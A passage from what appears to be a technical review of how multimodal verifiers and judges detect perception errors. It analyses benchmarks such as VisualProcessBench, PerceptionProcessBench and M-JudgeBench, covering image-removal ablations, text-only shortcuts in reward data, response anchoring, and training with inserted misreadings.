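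Let v be the share of perception errors among all wrong steps, and m their share among the missed ones. The miss rate for perception errors, divided by the miss rate for all other errors, is then

[m / (1 − m)] / [v / (1 − v)].

With m = 20/28, the top of this fraction is 2.5. The table gives the result for several values of v.

| Perception errors as a share of all wrong steps | Miss rate relative to other errors |
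|---|---|
| 40% | 3.8 times as high |
| 50% | 2.5 times as high |
| 60% | 1.7 times as high |
| 70% | 1.1 times as high |
| 80% | 0.6 times as high |

So VisualPRM may be much worse at catching misreadings than other errors, or about equally bad at both. The sample is also only 28 missed errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval for m of 53% to 85%. Even if exactly half of the wrong steps were perception errors, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 5.5.

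Kuang and colleagues sampled only VisualPRM's mistakes, so their count leaves out the misreadings it correctly rejected. Running VisualPRM on the steps that Gemini-2.5-Pro has already sorted by kind of error would give a miss rate for each kind without new annotation.

VisualPRM misses some blatant errors. In one example from *Grounding the Score*, a solution step assumes that a solid has a cylindrical hole that the figure doesn't show, and VisualPRM still rewards the step.

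### True and altered descriptions of puzzles

Ong and colleagues built a test, PerceptionProcessBench, that consists only of image descriptions. The images are abstract puzzles from PuzzleVQA, which supplies correct details of what each picture shows. For each of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-4.1 made one small, plausible change to the description. It also reworded the descriptions, which had followed templates. A verifier has to accept the 1,000 true descriptions and reject the 1,000 altered ones.

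A verifier that accepts every description gets an F1 of 66.7 for the true ones and 0 for the altered ones, so its macro-F1 is 33.3. Random guessing gets a macro-F1 of 50.

| Model | 3B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL without verifier training | 46.8 | 56.3 |
| Verifier trained without perception errors | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Verifier trained with perception errors | 66.8 | 70.3 |

Both verifiers trained without perception errors got exactly the same score as a verifier that accepts everything, so they must have accepted all or nearly all of the altered descriptions. This is partly because Ong and colleagues removed solutions with a perception error from the training data and hid the labels of the remaining perception steps during training. The verifiers therefore learned only from reasoning steps that followed accurate descriptions, and nothing in training penalized them for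 treating every description as true.

The result still shows that learning to check reasoning does not by itself teach a verifier to check the image. The training may even weaken that ability, since the 7B model scored 56.3 before it and 33.3 after. VisualPRM might do better because its Monte Carlo labels mark at least some misreadings as incorrect, but Ong and colleagues give no score for it on this test.

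The verifiers that accepted almost every description, including false ones, still helped choose solutions, at least on puzzles like these. The 3B one raised Gemma3-27B's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 58.0%, while the 3B verifier trained with perception errors raised it to 59.7%.

The verifiers trained with perception errors did much better but still missed many of the altered descriptions. The 7B verifier's macro-F1 of 70.3 could mean that it caught 70% of the altered descriptions and wrongly rejected 30% of the true ones, or that it caught only 45% and never rejected a true one. If it was at least as good at accepting true descriptions as at rejecting altered ones, it missed between 30% and 55% of the altered ones. The same calculation gives 33% to 60% for the 3B verifier.

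These rates may not carry over to other images. The RAVEN puzzles that dominate the training data also consist of simple shapes in regular patterns, so the verifiers were trained on many similar pictures. An altered detail may also break a puzzle's pattern, which would make the description look wrong even without the picture. On the other hand, the changes were deliberately subtle, and larger mistakes might be easier to catch.

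The 7B verifier did better than the 3B one on this test but worse at judging steps in general, with a macro-F1 of 58.6 on VisualProcessBench against 61.9. A verifier's overall macro-F1 is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches misreadings.

### Taking the image away

If a verifier used only the text, removing the image would not change its scores. *Grounding the Score* reports this test for its own verifier, EVPV-PRM, which receives both the image and a list of facts, such as lengths and angles, that another model extracts from the image. The table gives the macro-F1 on each part of VisualProcessBench.

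| Input besides the question and solution | DynaMath | MMMU | MathVerse | MathVision | WeMath | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 69.6 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| Image only | 65.8 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 62.4 | 66.1 | 64.1 |
| Extracted facts only | 58.4 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 | 54.9 |
| Neither | 54.5 | 43.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 48.2 |

The verifier loses 12.5 points without the image, 3.3 points without the list of facts, and 19.2 points without either, so the image matters much more than the list. This is strong evidence against the claim that verifiers in general use only the text.

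However, the drop is too large to come only from losing the ability to check visual claims. A score of 48.2 is no better than guessing, yet a reader without the image can still check the arithmetic. If 70% of the wrong steps were perception errors, and this reader missed all of them, caught 80% of the other errors and rejected 10% of the correct steps, the reader's macro-F1 would be about 56. EVPV-PRM scores lower, so it seems to lose some of its ability to judge the reasoning as well. This may be because its training examples came with images, and a model can behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data.

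Some of the drop may also come from losing the question. Kuang and colleagues list the MathVerse part of the benchmark as MathVerse-VO, the vision-only version, which prints the question inside the picture. Without the image, the verifier presumably has to judge a solution without the question. This could help explain why MathVerse falls by 24 points when both the image and the facts are removed, compared with 14 or 15 for the other three mathematics sets. It doesn't explain the 25-point drop on MMMU.

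The experiment therefore shows that EVPV-PRM depends on the image, but not how well it checks claims against the image. A verifier could use a diagram to work out what a question is about and still accept a wrong length. A better test would replace the image with a slightly different one, so that the input still looks normal and only the truth of certain steps changes.

### Errors in solutions that crop and zoom

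*What, Whether and How?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges detect different types of error. Its benchmark, ThinkWithImages-PRMBench, has 1,206 solutions with 12,714 steps. The solutions come from four small models that "think with images", meaning they can crop or enlarge parts of the image as they reason. Most of the questions are about what objects a scene contains, what they look like and where they are.

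Five annotators labelled the steps and sorted the wrong ones into seven types. Three are perception errors: failing to find an object, and getting an attribute such as colour or the relation between objects wrong. The other four are misunderstanding the question, giving an answer that doesn't fit the reasoning, misusing an image tool, and adding redundant steps. The table gives the detection rates of five of the twelve judges for five of the seven types.

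| Judge | Object not found | Wrong attribute | Wrong relation | Question misunderstood | Answer doesn't fit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 58.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 61.5% | 61.8% | 44.9% | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| Ovis2-34B | 66.2% | 56.4% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 68.3% |
| Gemma3-27B | 46.6% | 40.0% | 39.2% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.9% | 37.3% | 24.9% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
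| Humans | 82.2% | 85.4% | 85.1% | 83.2% | 85.8% |

These five judges miss between a third and three-quarters of the perception errors, depending on the judge and the type of error. Some smaller models miss nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, detects 5% to 11%.

Wrong relations are the hardest of the three types of perception error for ten of the twelve judges. Judges also did worst on spatial relations in VLRMBench, though the scoring rule might explain that result. Humans detect wrong relations about as easily as wrong attributes, so the difficulty seems to lie with the models.

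Four of the five judges in the table are best at catching answers that don't fit the reasoning, which a reader can see from the text alone. But all five catch more missing objects than misunderstood questions, so they are not always better at checking text than images. Missing objects may be unusually easy to notice here because the solution often includes the crop where the object should appear.

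Detection rates need to be read alongside false alarms, since a judge that rejected every step would detect every error. GPT-4o classified only 31.5% of all steps correctly, whereas calling every step correct would have achieved 52.8%. It must therefore have misjudged at least 40% of the correct steps, and more if it got any incorrect or neutral steps right. This makes its 64% detection rate for missing objects less impressive.

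Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the judges are biased toward accepting steps, reporting that Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly judges 78.9% of correct samples and 38.8% of incorrect ones. But its overall accuracy in their main results is 36.8%, which can't be an average of those two figures because it is lower than both. The two sets of results must use different measures, and it isn't clear which better reflects how often a judge accepts a false step. Comparing error types for the same judge is probably safer than relying on the absolute rates.

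All twelve judges are general models from 2025 or earlier, prompted to judge steps rather than trained to verify them. Even so, when Zhou and colleagues used three such judges to guide a search, three of the four models that wrote the solutions improved by 1% to 8%. One of those judges, InternVL2.5-78B, detects only 17% to 31% of perception errors.

### Misreadings behind a right answer

A solution can misread an image and still reach the right answer, and only checking the steps will reveal such an error. Chen, Yao and colleagues test this in one part of M-JudgeBench, their benchmark from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026). They started with easy visual questions that several models answered correctly, then inserted one error into a solution while keeping its final answer right. The judge must pick the better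 of the original and altered solutions, so guessing is right half the time.

This part of the benchmark has 738 pairs, divided among visual errors, logical errors and incidental slips such as a miscopied symbol. The table covers seven of the 20 judges and gives the share of pairs each one got right.

| Judge | Visual errors | Logical errors | Incidental slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
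| GPT-5 (thinking) | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 97.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 95.4% | 76.6% |
| R1-Reward | 79.8% | 79.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 53.6% | 57.1% | 48.4% |

Of the 20 judges, 18 did worse on visual errors than on logical ones, but the average difference was only about three points. The strongest models caught nearly all errors of both kinds. If judges generally ignored the image, the gap should be much wider, unless the text alone revealed most of the visual errors.

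As in MPBench, an inserted misreading will often contradict the rest of the solution, especially since the final answer has to stay correct. The judge also sees the original next to the altered version, so it can tell where they differ and only has to decide which of two claims is true. A step verifier normally gets one solution and has to find the doubtful claim itself.

The easy questions also help judges score well. In another part of M-JudgeBench, judges choose between a short correct answer and a detailed but wrong solution, on questions that none of the sampled solutions got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer only 23.3% of the time, and most of the other judges did so less than 10% of the time. This may partly be because judges prefer answers that come with an explanation, but the results suggest that the near-perfect scores depend on questions the judge can solve itself.

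Chen and colleagues did not include step verifiers such as VisualPRM either. The three specialized judges in their study, including R1-Reward, compare whole responses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model for both Ong and colleagues' 7B verifier and EVPV-PRM, did little better than guessing in this study, as it did on PerceptionProcessBench before verifier training. Most of the two verifiers' ability to catch misreadings must therefore come from their training or, for EVPV-PRM, from the extracted facts.

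### Evidence about charts

None of these tests scores misread charts separately. The closest result comes from *MMErroR*, where judges identify which of four error types each solution contains. Of the 1,997 solutions, 636 have a visual error. One group of 296 solutions covers data and analytics, and charts are a large part of it.

GPT-5.2 named the right type of error for 69.6% of this group and Gemini-3-Pro for 69.3%, compared with 64.3% and 66.7% over the whole benchmark. Human experts scored between 76.9% and 90.2% here, and guessing would score about 25%. Errors in solutions about data therefore don't seem harder for these models to diagnose than errors in other subjects. But the 69% covers all four types of error, so the rate for misread values could be much lower.

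The judges were also told that every solution contained an error. When they were allowed to answer "no error", Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on the whole benchmark fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. The test included no correct solutions, so it doesn't measure how often a judge would reject an accurate reading of a chart.

There are also individual examples. In one from *Grounding the Score*, a solution places the sharp corner of a graph at x = −2 when it is at x = 1, and EVPV-PRM rejects the steps that rely on the misreading. Kuang and colleagues show their verifier checking four sales figures in a heatmap, but the solution had read all four correctly, so the example doesn't show whether the verifier would have noticed a mistake.

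Charts would suit a larger test because a program can draw them from known numbers. The solution that reads this year's bar as 60 could be paired with one chart where the bar is at 60 and another where it is at 50. A verifier that checks the bar should accept step 2 for the first chart and reject it for the second. The solution's text would be the same in both cases, so the verifier could not tell them apart from the text alone. Repeating this with many charts would give both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate.

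## Why a verifier accepts a false visual claim

Showing a verifier the same solution with two different charts would reveal how often it accepts a misreading, but not why. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that a judge whose verdict stays the same when the image changes may be ignoring the image, or it may be using the image but failing to register the change. For example, a verifier that accepts a reading of 60 both when the bar is at 60 and when it is at 50 may never have checked the bar, or it may be unable to tell the two heights apart.

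The two causes need different remedies. A sharper image could help a verifier that can't read the bar, but not one that reads the bar correctly and still accepts the solution's false claim about it.

### Misreading the image or trusting the text

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes for models that judge whole responses. They paired correct responses with versions in which the reasoning was just as plausible and only visual details, such as a colour, a count or a spatial relation, were wrong. The judge should score the correct response higher, and they counted a tie as an error.

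They also tested the judge's own perception by asking it a question about the image. If the judge got both the question and the comparison wrong, they attributed the error to its perception. If it answered the question correctly but failed to favour the correct response, they attributed the error to response anchoring.

| Judge | Comparisons judged correctly | Errors from misreading the image | Errors from response anchoring |
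|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

Response anchoring accounts for a little over half of each judge's errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed the direct question in at least 14.0% of comparisons and so answered it correctly in at most 86.0%. Anchoring errors occur only where the judge answered correctly, and they made up 16.4% of all comparisons, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged at least 19% of the comparisons for which it had answered the question correctly. For Flex-Judge, the figure is at least 16%.

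These estimates of response anchoring are probably too high. A judge can pass the direct question by guessing, or because the question doesn't depend on the altered detail. A judge that reads a detail correctly four times out of five will also sometimes pass the question and then misread the same detail during the comparison. Asking the question several times would show how often this happens.

An example from Park and colleagues shows what anchoring can look like. A response gives the number of green particles as nine in one flask and seven in another, and a human annotator gives it one point out of five. A judge starts to count the particles in the second flask, then notes the response's count of seven, adopts it and gives full marks. The example doesn't show whether this judge could have counted them correctly if asked.

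In an example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), two answers describe a picture of a cat on a black laptop, but one calls the laptop silver. The judge, Phi-4-Multimodal, prefers that answer and criticizes the other for leaving out the silver colour. When it writes its own description of the picture first, it calls the laptop black and rejects the false answer. The false answer is also more detailed, so a preference for detail may have contributed to the first verdict.

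*MJ1* (2026), another study of multimodal judges, cites earlier work that suggests how this could happen inside a model. According to that work, image information largely stops spreading well before the final layers, and vision-language models do much worse on visual tasks than their own image encoders because they rely too heavily on what is likely from the language alone. If so, a judge could also fail the direct question even though its encoder had captured the detail. Some of the errors in the table's third column would then come from poor use of the image too.

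### One fault or two

Park and colleagues also tested pairs in which the bad response had both visual and logical faults. The judges chose the correct response in more than 80% of these pairs, but their accuracy fell by over 10 points when only the visual details were wrong. The group concludes that judges reliably reject a response only when its reasoning is faulty too, because faulty reasoning provides clues that don't depend on the image.

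The result does show that a judge can do well on responses with both kinds of fault without checking the image carefully. But it doesn't show that judges are better at noticing logical faults, because two faults are easier to notice than one. Suppose a judge notices any single fault with probability d, and guesses if it notices nothing. Its accuracy is

(1 + d) / 2 with one fault, and 1 − (1 − d)² / 2 with two.

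With d = 0.39, these come to 69.5% and 81.4%. The first figure is Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in the table above. The 12-point difference fits the reported drop, even though this hypothetical judge is equally good at detecting visual and logical faults.

Testing responses with only logical faults would distinguish the two explanations. M-JudgeBench includes such responses, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did only slightly better on logical errors than on visual ones. So the stronger evidence that judges rely on the text is that they accept false descriptions of images they can read.

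### From judges to step verifiers

Neither judge in this study scores single steps, so applying the diagnosis to step verifiers is an inference. It is reasonable because step verifiers start from the same kind of vision-language model and also take the solution's text as input. Response anchoring may even be worse in a step verifier, which is given the false description without a true one to compare it with. But training on labelled perception errors may make a verifier less likely to accept false visual claims.

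Kuang and colleagues explain the errors of existing step verifiers in two ways. They think VisualPRM accepted false descriptions because its own perception is limited. They also argue that verifiers are sycophantic, meaning that a false claim in a step makes them more likely to judge the step correct, whatever the image shows. Their inspection can't separate the two explanations because they didn't test whether VisualPRM could read the details it got wrong.

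That would be harder to test with VisualPRM than with a general judge, because VisualPRM is trained to reply with "+" or "−" and may no longer answer ordinary questions well. The model it was trained from could answer them instead, but the training may have changed how well VisualPRM reads images.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A verifier may also ignore the image because it could do well in training from the text alone. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied this in reward models that score whole answers. They used three datasets of questions about images, in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. For each dataset, they trained two models from InternVL2-8B, one with the images and one without. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred answer higher on new pairs from the same dataset.

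| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Models can pick the better answer almost as well without the images, so the text of the answers must reveal which one is better. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted. These details often have nothing to do with the question, so a model can learn to reject answers that contain irrelevant descriptions. Any verifier trained on inserted errors could learn a similar shortcut. Answer length explains little, because the models without images did only slightly worse when the preferred and rejected answers were equally long on average.

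Such shortcuts can fail on other data. The models trained with images averaged 91.4% on their own datasets but 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID had a perfect score on that dataset but got 47.8% on one of the others, slightly worse than guessing.

To test whether the shortcuts caused the drop, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only model judged correctly and pairs that it misjudged. The model trained with images was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the first group, although it had the images for both. The shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, since both models would also fail on pairs that are mislabelled or hard.

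Better evidence comes from giving more weight in training to pairs that were difficult for the text-only model. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy on the original datasets by about one point. Shortcuts can also make best-of-N selection lower a model's score. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied visual questions, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection but only 39.9 when the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V chose from 64 answers. It scored 44.5 when the reward model was trained with the new weighting.

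Datasets for step verifiers also contain shortcuts. In VL-PRM300K, more than 99% of the solutions to RAVEN puzzles contain an error, so recognizing the question type is nearly enough to predict that a solution contains one. In VisualPRM400K, a step's position helps predict its label.

EVPV-PRM needs the image, since its macro-F1 fell by 12.5 points without it. But that result comes from VisualProcessBench. People labelled the steps in that benchmark, and shortcuts from the training data may not work there. Li and colleagues removed the images from data like the training data, where shortcuts work best. Training a step verifier on VisualPRM400K without images would show how much of the usual performance comes from text alone.

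For *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of many datasets, some of which contain no images. All the models in the table start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column covers hallucination questions, where the worse answer typically describes something the image doesn't show.

| Training data | Includes images? | Average on multimodal benchmarks | Hallucination questions |
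|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | Yes | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| RLAIF-V | Yes | 65.1 | 92.4 |
| MMPR | Yes | 64.0 | 95.5 |
| Ultra-Hard | No | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| Olmo-2 | No | 69.8 | 57.6 |

On average, the two models trained only on text beat two of the three trained with images. They do much worse on hallucination, where guessing would score about 50. A model can therefore have a good average on benchmarks with images and still be poor at detecting invented details. The models that score above 90 may not be relying entirely on the image, because false answers in the training data and the test could share patterns of wording, as they do in POVID.

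### Better scores from training without images

Models that solve problems can also improve on image benchmarks without learning from images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the right format. They trained one version with the real diagrams, one with a plain gray rectangle in place of each diagram, and one with no image. They then tested every version with the real diagrams.

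| Training | Accuracy with real diagrams | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | |
| With real diagrams | 41.3% | 23.8 |
| Without images | 31.2% | 13.7 |
| With gray rectangles | 30.0% | 12.5 |

Training without any diagrams produces more than half of the gain from ordinary training. For the 7B model, training with gray rectangles instead of diagrams produced 78% of the gain (95% confidence interval, 64% to 92%). The shares for the 3B model were about the same on questions where the untrained model had already given a readable answer, so learning to state answers in the right format isn't the main reason for this gain.

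Yet the models still needed the diagrams during the test, since without them no version gained more than five points over the untrained model. The models had apparently become better at using what they could already see. The usual test for a verifier is to remove the image. If EVPV-PRM's score then drops, the verifier uses the image, but its training may still not have taught it to read images more accurately.

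Ye and colleagues tested more directly whether models read images, using pairs of plots. Each pair shares a question, such as what the coordinate of a named point is, but the point is in a different place in each plot, so the answers differ. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that ignores the image always scores zero. Ordinary training with real diagrams raised the 3B model's score on these pairs by 1.8 points, which the group considers equivalent to no change.

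In two longer runs, which also trained the image encoder, accuracy on the pairs fell from 45.5% to about 41%, while accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to about 44%. Anyone who looked only at Geometry3K would have concluded that the model was getting better at reading diagrams.

These models write solutions, and training a verifier could have different effects. But Flex-Judge suggests that judges can improve in the same way. Its training examples contain only text, yet it made fewer errors of both kinds than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the altered descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is probably its starting model, since the 32B version of Flex-Judge starts from a Qwen2.5-VL model. If so, learning to reason about text made it better at rejecting false descriptions of images. Training without visual errors doesn't always help, though, since the verifiers that Ong and colleagues trained without perception errors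 accepted nearly every false description.

### Do the policy and the verifier share misreadings?

Researchers often build a verifier from the same model as the policy, or from a closely related one, so the two may misread the same images. Suppose each misreads 20% of charts. If their mistakes are independent, the verifier correctly reads 80% of the charts that the policy misreads. If they misread the same charts, the verifier correctly reads none of them, even though its overall accuracy is still 80%.

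A verifier that misreads a bar as 45 can still reject a solution that misreads it as 60. It would accept the false step only if it made the same mistake, reading the bar as 60 or close to it.

Verifiers may share misreadings with their policies. This is a conjecture, but Ye and colleagues have related evidence about policies. They compared the three runs of the 3B model trained with gray rectangles. Each run failed on 45 to 51 of the plot pairs that the starting model had solved, and these were largely the same pairs across runs. All three runs answered 40 individual plots incorrectly, and on 39 of those plots they all gave the same wrong answer. These 39 answers included 11 different values, so the runs weren't just repeating one number. A run trained with real diagrams gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 39 plots.

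Models built from the same base model can therefore make identical mistakes even after separate training. But these runs all learned the same task, and a verifier learns a different one, which may change what it gets wrong. The comparison also includes no models built from a different base, so it cannot show whether the shared base causes the shared mistakes. Some plots may be easy to misread in a particular way, in which case building the verifier from another model would help less than these results suggest.

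The extreme case is a model that checks its own solutions. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) tested this on geometry problems and found that giving the model the image again doesn't necessarily help it judge whether a solution is correct. Majority vote also did better than letting the model choose. The image may add so little because the model misreads it the same way both times, or because the model ignores it when checking a solution.

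If shared misreadings were a large problem, verifiers should help less with policies from their own family. The best-of-N results support this only weakly. When the 7B verifier of Ong and colleagues scored whole solutions, it beat majority vote by less with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, than with Gemma3-12B. VisualPRM, which was trained on solutions from InternVL2.5 models, beat the vote by less with InternVL2.5-8B than with MiniCPM-V2.6. But the verifier of Ong and colleagues didn't beat the vote at all with Gemma3-27B, which goes against the conjecture. The policies also differ in how often they are right and how much their solutions vary, which could easily explain these differences.

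A direct test would take images that the policy has misread and ask two models for the same values. One would be the model the verifier was trained from, and the other would have equal overall accuracy but come from a different family. If the verifier's starting model repeated the policy's wrong values much more often than the other model did, that would be good evidence for shared misreadings and a reason to build verifiers from a different model family than the policy's.

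## Training verifiers on perception errors

A verifier needs training examples in which the reasoning is coherent but a claim about the image is false, so that it learns not to rely on the text. Developers can collect misreadings that models make on their own, which are realistic, but someone has to notice them. Developers can also insert misreadings into correct solutions, so that the exact location of each error is known, but these errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

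### Labelling the description as well as the reasoning

VL-PRM300K has labels for both image descriptions and reasoning steps. To see what the description labels contribute, Ong and colleagues also tested verifiers trained without perception errors. The table gives the policies' average accuracy on MMMU, MathVista and the two puzzle sets when a verifier chose among whole solutions.

| Policy | Unaided | 3B verifier, with perception errors | 3B verifier, without | 7B verifier, with perception errors | 7B verifier, without |
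|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0% | 53.4% | 51.1% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7% | 54.4% | 51.4% | 55.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3% | 59.7% | 58.0% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.0% | 63.3% | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.9% |

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy, the 3B verifier loses about two-thirds of its gain when its training data has no perception errors. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it loses less than a tenth. Ong and colleagues infer that larger policies perceive images better, which would leave the verifier fewer misreadings to catch. But larger policies also gain mostly on the puzzles, where majority vote outperformed the verifiers for Gemma3-27B. Much of their gain may not require a verifier that checks the image.

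The effect on the smaller policies is clearer on MathVista. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 67.8% unaided. Verifiers trained with perception errors raise this to 69.0% and 69.8%, while those trained without them leave it almost unchanged, at 67.9% and 68.2%. For Gemma3-12B, the verifiers trained without perception errors lower accuracy from 58.9% to 57.3% and 58.2%. So the smaller policies' gains on this benchmark depend almost entirely on training the verifiers with perception errors.

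Leaving out the perception errors also removes about 193,000 of the dataset's 290,000 solutions. The smaller size probably isn't why the verifiers got worse, since the version with fewer puzzles has only 131,000 solutions and worked about as well as the full set.

The method relies on solutions that keep description and reasoning separate. Ong and colleagues also prompted their policies to write this way at test time, so the ablation doesn't measure how much the labels would help with solutions that mix the two, such as "since the bar at 60 is higher than last year's, the quantity grew".

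### Inserting misreadings into correct solutions

In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, Luo and colleagues trained the URSA verifier on about 1.1 million solutions. Most of the labels come from a binary search for the first error in wrong solutions. The pipeline samples continuations from the middle step. If any of them reaches the right answer, it searches the second half next; otherwise, it searches the first half. Repeating this finds the first error in an eight-step solution with three checks instead of eight.

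A lucky guess can make this search miss an early error. If step 2 misreads the figure but a continuation from step 4 guesses the right option, the search will place the first error in steps 5 to 8 and count step 2 as correct. The dataset also marks every step as correct in its roughly 180,000 solutions with right answers, so it mislabels any misreading that didn't affect the answer.

Luo and colleagues therefore added about 302,000 solutions with inserted misreadings. Gemini-1.5-Flash made them in three stages:

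1. It writes a caption that captures as much of the figure's mathematical content as possible.
2. It picks a detail in a correct solution that someone could easily confuse, and replaces it with a similar one.
3. It continues the reasoning from the false detail and marks every step from there on as incorrect.

This procedure could turn the correct solution of the chart question into the one that misreads the bar as 60. After the third stage, the later steps are consistent with the misreading, so a verifier can't find the error by looking for a contradiction in the text.

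However, the third stage also labels the valid subtraction and division as incorrect, which is common with Monte Carlo labeling. Luo and colleagues found that policies rewarded directly for high step scores wrote shorter solutions with fewer steps. They attribute this to the labels, which train the verifier to give later steps low scores.

The table shows how well the URSA verifier chose among eight solutions. The MathVista figures cover only geometry problems.

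| Policy | Benchmark | One solution | Majority vote | URSA verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URSA-8B | MathVerse | 45.7% | 50.1% | 54.2% |
| URSA-8B | MathVista | 81.7% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| URSA-8B | MathVision | 28.7% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| AtomThink-EMOVA | MathVerse | 42.5% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| AtomThink-EMOVA | MathVista | 75.9% | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| AtomThink-EMOVA | MathVision | 24.9% | 26.8% | 29.0% |

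The verifier beats majority vote in every row, and it also did so with 4, 16 and 32 solutions. It starts from URSA-8B and was trained on that model's errors, but its average gain over majority vote is nearly as large for AtomThink-EMOVA (2.0 points) as for URSA-8B (2.3 points). What it learned is therefore not specific to URSA-8B's mistakes.

This comparison doesn't show how much the inserted misreadings contributed, because the verifier learned from both kinds of data. A verifier that checked only the logic could also beat the vote by a few points.

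### Ranking a correct response above a misread one

Park and colleagues also insert visual errors, but they train a judge to compare responses instead of labelling steps. For each question, their judge, Perception-Judge, sees three responses:

- a correct one, C
- one with false visual details but the same line of reasoning, V
- one with both false visual details and faulty logic, VL

GPT-5 wrote the altered versions. It first checked that the original response matched the answer key, then listed three to six details, such as a count or a colour, that are visible in the image but not mentioned in the question. It then changed some of these details without changing the format or level of detail of the response. This consistency removes some of the shortcuts that let other reward models recognize bad answers by their wording. Others may remain, since GPT-5 rewrote V and VL but not C.

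The judge scores each response, and the scores determine a ranking. The training reward depends on how close this ranking is to the intended one.

| Ranking, best first | Reward |
|---|---|
| C, V, VL | 1 |
| C, VL, V or V, C, VL | 2/3 |
| V, VL, C or VL, C, V | 1/3 |
| VL, V, C | 0 |

The reward is the share of the three pairs that the judge orders correctly. If the output doesn't have the required format, the reward is zero.

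A judge that ignores the image can still earn most of this reward. If it always detects the faulty logic and ranks VL last, but orders C and V at random, its average reward is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 5/6, compared with 1/2 for a random ranking. But the training method, GRPO, compares five attempts at the same question with one another. If all five rank VL last, their rewards differ only by the order of C and V, so the judge still has to learn to tell C and V apart.

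Park and colleagues trained the 7B version of Perception-Judge from Flex-Judge, using about 3,000 questions. When they repeated their test with altered visual details, both kinds of error were less common.

| Judge | Errors from misreading the image | Errors from response anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Response anchoring fell by almost half, and misreading fell by a little under a third. This would fit if the training mostly taught the judge to use visual information it could already extract. But the test responses contain the same kind of alteration as the training responses, so part of the improvement could come from recognizing how altered responses are written.

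The judge improved less on a benchmark of human judgments, where its agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training examples for each version, agreement was 64.1% after training on ordinary pairs of better and worse responses, 64.4% with pairs containing inserted visual errors, and 64.8% with the full ranking reward. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore doesn't depend on the visual errors. The breakdown into misreading and anchoring doesn't include a judge trained on ordinary pairs, so it can't show whether that training would also have made the judge less prone to anchoring.

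Results on the benchmark's chart questions are mixed. After training, the 7B judge's scores correlated slightly better with human scores (0.545, up from 0.513), but its agreement with humans on pairs of responses fell from 56.4% to 54.6%, and its rankings of several responses matched human rankings less closely. A 4B version, trained from a newer Qwen model, improved slightly on all three measures. Only 7% of the training questions are about charts, all of them from MapQA, a set of questions about maps.

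The altered responses must also end in a different answer from the original. The training set therefore has no cases where a solution misreads the bar as 60 but correctly concludes that the quantity grew. Perception-Judge scores whole responses, so a low score doesn't show which statement is false.

### Returning the false claims as exact text

Perceval, a verifier from *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), does identify the false statement. It compares each claim a response makes about the image with the image and writes out its analysis. It then lists the false claims word for word or reports that the response is correct. For the misread chart solution, it should return "This year's bar stands at 60." For the solution that divides by the wrong figure, it should report no error, because it checks only for perception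 errors.

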